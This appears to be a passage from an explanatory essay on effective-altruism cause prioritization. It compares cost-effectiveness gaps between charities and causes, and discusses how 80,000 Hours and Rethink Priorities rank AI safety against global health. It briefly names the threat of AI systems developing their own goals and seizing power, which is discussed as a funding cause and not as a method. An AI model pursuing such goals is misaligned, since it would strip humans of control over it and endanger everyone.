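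*Effectiveness is a Conjunction of Multipliers* (Thomas Kwa, 2022) illustrates this with a software engineer who buys socks for her colleagues. Giving the socks to local homeless people would do 40 times as much good, and giving them to the poorest people in the world would do 10 times as much as that, or 400 times as much as her original gift. It is debatable whether she would be changing her intervention or her cause.

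Todd agreed that his data left out advocacy and research, but replied that every added multiplier also adds a chance that the project won't work at all. He also argued that a donor who always picked from the top 1% of projects would do at most 100 times better than the mean, even if the other 99% achieved nothing. He doubted that anyone could choose so well, since projects such as advocacy often have more than a 1% chance of doing harm. He still estimated that a donor could do about 10 times better than the mean, with a range of 3 to 100.

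The same ceiling applies to causes. If there are 100 causes and each counts equally, the best can be at most 100 times better than the mean. A thousandfold gap is possible only against a weaker baseline, such as a typical or poor cause. The baseline also matters for the top health interventions in the 2006 data, which are 52 times better than the median but 11 times better than the mean.

The commenter also objected that estimates of the gaps between causes depend on calculations about things like the value of the future, which are far more speculative than trial results. Todd conceded that these estimates should be shrunk more than those of the differences between interventions. He had tried to allow for this, but said he might not have gone far enough. If a thousandfold gap shrank as much as the bednet estimate did, it would be about 67-fold, which is within his range for the choice of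 intervention.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Plant, McGuire and colleagues (2025) write in *Giving to others* that nobody has measured the cost-effectiveness of a representative sample of charities. They collected 24 evaluations, including two of hypothetical charities, that measure benefits in wellbeing-years (WELLBYs). One WELLBY is a one-point rise on a ten-point wellbeing scale for one person for a year. Advocacy against lead exposure in Ghana cost about $9 per WELLBY, while guide dogs in Britain cost nearly $41,000. One evaluation, of deworming, gave no clear figure.

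Of the other 23, the 11 charities in poorer countries average about 39 WELLBYs per $1,000 and the 12 in rich countries about 2.5, a 15-fold gap. The best charity in poorer countries produces only about three times its group's mean per dollar, and the best in rich countries about five times. On the logarithmic measure, the gap between the groups accounts for about 65% of the variance, compared with 36% in Todd's health data. This supports Karnofsky's guess, but the sample may exaggerate the gap. Plant's own Happier Lives Institute evaluated ten of the 11 charities in poorer countries. It added guide dog and lifeboat charities to the rich-country group because the existing evaluations had left out well-known charities.

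Effective altruists were still arguing on their forum about the thousandfold claim. One post, *We don't have evidence that the best charities are over 1000x …*, objected that people often support the claim with Ord's paper, which covers only health interventions in developing countries. One reply argued that Todd's method hides the very best charities, because the top 2.5% can never average more than 50 times the mean (the limit is actually 40). Todd's ratios of 8 to 20 are well below that limit, but his datasets are too small to show how cost-effective the top 0.1% can be. Another reply attributed much of the gap between the best and average charities to poor choice of cause. It rated the arts and poverty relief in rich countries as at least 1,000 times less cost-effective, but offered no data.

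Rethink Priorities took the other side in May 2026, when it launched a fund that gives across causes. The organization is highly skeptical that any one cause is clearly superior, and argues that interventions within a cause differ dramatically in cost-effectiveness, risk and timing. It bases this case more on moral uncertainty and diminishing returns than on measured differences in cost-effectiveness. For now it compares specialized funds instead of individual projects, partly because it lacks the capacity to assess a wide range of projects itself.

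### Two invented cases

Suppose a donor can choose a weaker or a stronger cause, and then fund either a random project or the best one within it. In the first scenario, the average project in the stronger cause is worth 100 times the average project in the weaker one, and the best project in each cause is worth 10 times that cause's average. In the second scenario, the stronger cause's average is only 3 times higher, but the best project in each cause is worth 30 times the average. In both scenarios, a random project in the weaker cause is worth 1 on average.

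| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Random project, weaker cause | 1 | 1 |
| Best project, weaker cause | 10 | 30 |
| Random project, stronger cause | 100 | 3 |
| Best project, stronger cause | 1,000 | 90 |

In the first case she should put most of her effort into choosing the cause, because even the best project in the weaker cause does less good than a random one in the stronger cause. In the second case she should concentrate on finding the best project, because choosing the wrong cause reduces her impact by only a factor of three.

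Rethink Priorities' researchers included both situations among the "cruxes" that should decide how the movement divides its effort. They favour ranking causes when causes vary a lot and the interventions inside them vary little, and comparing interventions across causes when interventions vary more than causes do. They add that comparing across causes can be worthwhile even if interventions vary widely in only some causes. In the second case, if the best project in the stronger cause were only 5 times that cause's mean, it would be worth 15, half as much as the best project in the weaker cause, and a donor who had already ruled out the weaker cause would miss the better project.

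Another of their cruxes is whether a donor can get the information she needs to recognize a 30-fold project. If the evidence in the second case is so noisy that the best project she can identify is only twice as good as the mean, choosing the right cause matters more than choosing the right intervention. The researchers therefore recommend relying on cause rankings where details about interventions are too hard to obtain, as in the more speculative work on existential risk. They recommend focusing on interventions for people who trust only trials and quick feedback, and who doubt that anyone can know whether global health as a whole is a better cause than AI risk.

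## How does the choice of method affect the ranking of AI safety?

AI safety, meaning work to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, can rank above global health under either method. Its lead ranges from about twentyfold to many trillionfold, though on some assumptions it ranks below global health.

### 80,000 Hours' ranking

In 2016, 80,000 Hours gave ITN scores to ten problem areas, with two points for each factor of ten. According to the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts, risks from AI ranked first and health in poor countries ranked last, rated over a thousand times less promising. By 80,000 Hours' own standard, that gap was far too wide to be a close call. Readers could take a quiz to substitute their own assumptions.

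80,000 Hours later stopped publishing scores. Arden Koehler, its website director, explained on the EA Forum that the calculations weren't driving the staff's views and made the ranking look more precise than it was. In the less formal process she described, she started from the previous list, surveyed staff and outside advisers, and made the final decision herself. When a forum user suggested scoring problems on whatever did drive the staff's views, Koehler said she was unsure because new scores would probably still look too precise, though the ITN framework continued to shape the ranking substantially. Dropping the scores gave a more honest picture of the uncertainty, but it made the ranking harder to check, because readers who disagreed could no longer find the number responsible and change it, as they could with the 2016 result.

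In 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its career guide, Benjamin Todd puts three problems in a near tie at the top: loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change rank lower. Todd's case for AI rests mainly on the problem's scale and how few people work on it. A catastrophe could kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing. Yet only about 1,000 people research how to make AI systems act as intended or limit the damage if they don't, and only tens work directly on concentration of power.

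The figure of 1,000 comes from a 2025 estimate of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* gives a looser figure of fewer than 10,000 people working to reduce the risks from AI. If returns are logarithmic, the estimated value of an extra person is ten times higher with 1,000 people than with 10,000.

Todd thinks work on AI risks is plausibly 100 times more impactful than work on the best global health interventions. He starts by noting that AI risks receive less than 1% as much investment as global health. If the two problems were equally large and solvable, logarithmic returns would make extra work on AI about 100 times as effective. The larger scale of AI risk raises this figure, while its lower solvability and regression to the mean reduce it. Todd arrives at his estimate of 100 by trying to balance these factors.

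Todd also gives a more direct estimate. If 10,000 people could together lower the risk by one percentage point, they would save an expected 80 million people alive today, or 8,000 each. Todd thinks this is perhaps 20 times as many as one person could save by donating to global health throughout a career. He considers the estimate low, and it leaves out future generations. Still, 80,000 Hours would once have considered a factor of 20 a close comparison.

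80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to focus on helping the transition to artificial general intelligence go well. It no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, and it warns that its views on them are unlikely to stay current. This makes Plant's worry about overlooked solutions more pressing, because 80,000 Hours may not notice an excellent new intervention in global health.

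Its staff say the ranking depends on several of their beliefs. They expect AGI to transform the world, perhaps soon, give great weight to existential risks and future generations, and are willing to back work that may achieve nothing. Someone who rejected all of these beliefs would move factory farming and global health up the list, and might put global health first if she also gave no weight to animals. But someone who cared only about people alive today could still put AI and pandemics on top if she expected transformative AGI by 2030.

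### What does a reduction in risk cost?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for reducing existential risk that doesn't use neglectedness. He supposed that Earth could support at least a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lives for 100 years, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom treated this as a lower bound, because it leaves out people who might live in space and minds that might run on computers.

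The bound applies to the benefit, not the cost, so a donor still needs to know what her money would buy. If such a reduction cost more than $500 billion, each life saved would cost more than $5,000, and a donor who counts future lives equally would do better to buy bednets.

Hilary Greaves and MacAskill tried to fill this gap in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2021 working paper from the Global Priorities Institute. They compared bednets with several ways of protecting the long-term future, including AI safety. They assumed that AI had at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. On these assumptions, $1 billion lowers the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, and $100 lowers it by one in a trillion.

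The value of that reduction depends on how many lives are at stake. The first three rows below use the paper's estimates of the number of future lives. The last applies the same assumptions to people alive today.

| Lives at stake | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 |
| 8 billion (people alive today) | 0.008 |

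At $5,000 per life, bednets save 0.02 lives per $100. AI safety ranks far above bednets on all three of the paper's estimates, but below them if the donor counts only people alive today. It overtakes bednets when the donor counts more than about 20 billion lives. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% instead of 0.1%, AI safety would save 0.08 lives per $100 among people alive today, and would rank above bednets even if the donor ignored future generations.

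Greaves and MacAskill chose the 1% reduction by judgment, so their estimate is at least as speculative as a score for solvability. It is also hardly an estimate of a specific intervention, because it averages over a billion dollars of "carefully targeted spending" on AI safety, which could mean research, lobbying or training new researchers. It therefore doesn't help a donor choose between two research groups.

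The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized such arguments on different grounds. Astronomical benefits require people to reduce the risk now and keep it very low for a long time afterwards, which may be more than any one career or grant can do. Koehler agreed that this makes astronomical value unlikely, but thought reducing existential risk could still be very valuable.

An example shows how both could be right. Suppose the risk of extinction stays at 1% per century forever and 10 billion people live in each century. Humanity would last about 100 centuries on average, so about a trillion lives would be at stake. On Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety would save one life. AI safety would still be more cost-effective than bednets, but by a factor of 50 instead of trillions.

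### AI projects and health charities on one scale

In 2023 Rethink Priorities published the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, which expresses the value of health, animal and existential risk projects in DALYs averted per $1,000. For health charities, it uses estimates from organizations such as GiveWell and adds a range of uncertainty. For animal projects, it multiplies the number of animals helped by the improvement in their lives. It then discounts the result to reflect the animals' probability of being sentient and their capacity for welfare.

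The model needs more steps for existential risk projects. In each run, it determines at random whether the project has any effect, whether that effect is good or bad, and whether a catastrophe happens. It then counts the years of human life gained or lost. The model does 150,000 runs, drawing each input from a range the user can change. By default, it counts only the next 1,000 years.

A forum user posted the results that the model gave with its default settings. These are some of them:

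| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Direct cash transfers | 2 |
| GiveWell's bar for funding | 21 |
| Cage-free campaign for hens | 714 |
| AI misalignment "megaproject" | 1,611 |
| Small AI misalignment project | 1,718 |
| Small AI misuse project | 269,000 |

Derek Shiller, who wrote the overview of the model, replied that people should put very little trust in the defaults for these projects, because the team had struggled to agree on them. The existential risk figures also changed from run to run. They are useful mainly to show what a ranking of causes can hide. The small misalignment project (misalignment means that an AI system's goals conflict with ours) is about 80 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's bar, but only 2.4 times as cost-effective as the hen campaign. The misuse project is more than 150 times as cost-effective as the misalignment project. If real projects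 differed this much, choosing the right AI project would matter more than choosing AI over global health.

When the team extended the time horizon and used inputs it found plausible, existential risk projects had by far the highest expected value. Most of that value came from extreme values of a few very uncertain inputs, above all how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads through space. The results varied so much that the team couldn't tell from 150,000 runs whether a project's expected value was positive or negative. The average stabilized only after billions of runs.

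Several other assumptions can change the ranking. Giving hens less moral weight moves the egg campaign down, and aversion to risk counts against projects that will probably achieve nothing. The model draws each input independently, but Rethink Priorities notes that if AI projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest, their expected value might be massively negative.

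Readers also objected that the model counts centuries of benefits from preventing extinction but leaves out the long-term effects of health and animal projects. One thought it undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Another replied that, as Thorstad also argues, values that large require the risk of extinction to fall to almost nothing.

### How sure can anyone be?

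If moral assumptions can reverse the ranking, a donor's confidence in it should depend on how well she can support those assumptions. Marcus Davis (2025), the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, argues in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* that most conclusions about the best cause or intervention rest on philosophical evidence that isn't robust enough for high confidence. He is especially doubtful about the rules people use to act when they are unsure which moral theory is right, because the evidence for any one rule is weak and different rules can give radically different answers.

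One forum reply questioned the idea of moral uncertainty itself, asking how people with only a vague grasp of moral reality could be confident that it exists. A more practical reply is that donors have to choose anyway. 80,000 Hours says of rankings in general that people who refuse to compare problems still prioritize some of them, but without much thought.

Davis's argument applies to direct comparisons of interventions as much as to rankings of causes, since both depend on a view about animals and future people. It has less force against people who support AI safety for the sake of those alive today. They can set aside most of the philosophy, but they need to be right about the size of the risk and what money can do about it.

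The Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026, follows a new model that is meant to account for this uncertainty. The options include GiveWell's All Grants Fund, three animal welfare funds and Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. At launch, the model scored each option under 14 worldviews, which differ on matters such as the moral weight of animals, the value of the distant future, and risk. It then combined the results using nine methods, because philosophers don't agree on a single method.

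This limits how much the far future can affect the allocation. Some of the worldviews give it no weight. Others give it some weight but are averse to risk, and these may reject a fund that works on catastrophes because its projects could make things worse. One commenter said the launch allocation gave 46% to animal welfare, and thought this was too much because AI might soon make today's animal charities irrelevant. Davis replied that the model already cut the cost-effectiveness of everything except AI safety by 40% to allow for such changes. Raising the cut to 90% gave AI safety little more money. It also reduced the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the cut applies to nuclear and biological risks too.

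Davis chose 40% after informally asking several people, and he wanted to improve the figure. By November 2026, according to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model let users set a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if they expect AI to make the fund's work more effective. The division of extinction risk among AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics is still a guess, and small changes to it can shift significant parts of the budget. The fund's first round distributed more than $700,000, according to Nenadov Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*.

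### What a high rank leaves open

A donor who accepts that AI is the most important problem still has to find a project that can use her money well, which gets harder as more people move into the field. 80,000 Hours tells readers that they may have 100 times as much impact in an opportunity that suits them better. Todd's estimate of the gap between AI and global health is equally large, so for some people a very good job in global health could do more good than a poorly suited one in AI safety.

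The project may not help at all. Todd concedes that progress on AI risk is much harder to see than progress on global health or factory farming, and that people disagree radically about what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the only answer is to stop building generally capable AI. Others, often at AI companies, expect to solve the problem in the normal course of building the systems. Most people in AI safety are betting on a middle position, that careful research can succeed but might not happen without a deliberate effort. Extra money for technical research does the most good if they are right. If the problem can't be solved in time, the research will fail, and if the companies would solve it anyway, the research will change little.

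The default settings of the 2023 model reflected this doubt. They gave the misalignment megaproject, which would cost at least $8 billion, a 2.7% chance of having an effect and a 30% chance that any effect would be harmful. One reader thought $8 billion should achieve more. Shiller replied that the technical problem might be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or so easy that the money wasn't needed. Even if effort could solve it, getting companies and governments to adopt the solution looked extremely difficult.

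AI projects can also undermine each other. Rethink Priorities points out that several AI funders may be trying to influence policy in the same country, where one group's mistake could reduce the others' chances of success. Bednet programs in different countries seldom have this problem. Even an accurate estimate of what one AI policy project achieves by itself could therefore miss much of the project's effect.

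Someone who prioritizes AI also has to decide which AI problem to work on. For years 80,000 Hours listed "risks from artificial intelligence" as one problem, and mostly meant the danger that AI systems would develop their own goals and seize power. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill proposed treating several AI problems as separate causes. Besides AI safety, his list includes AI character (the values and dispositions that developers give their systems), the welfare and rights of digital minds, and the risk that a small group uses AI to stage a coup.

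80,000 Hours made a similar change in its June 2025 *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, adding AI-enabled power grabs near the top and expanding its coverage of more speculative problems, such as the moral status of digital minds. It suggested that working on power grabs might be even more important than working on AI takeover, partly because so few people do it.

Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and control and 50 on concentration of power. If the two problems are equally large and solvable and returns are logarithmic, the next person does 20 times as much good working on concentration of power. Todd's direct estimate of the advantage of AI work over donating to global health is also 20 times. In 2016, a donor would have chosen between the two AI problems after picking AI as her cause, whereas a donor using MacAskill's list chooses between them when she picks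 a cause.

The twentyfold figure could easily be wrong, since nobody knows whether the two problems are equally large or solvable. 80,000 Hours says power grabs may turn out to be less pressing as more people study them, or may add little danger if others deal with the other problems on its list.
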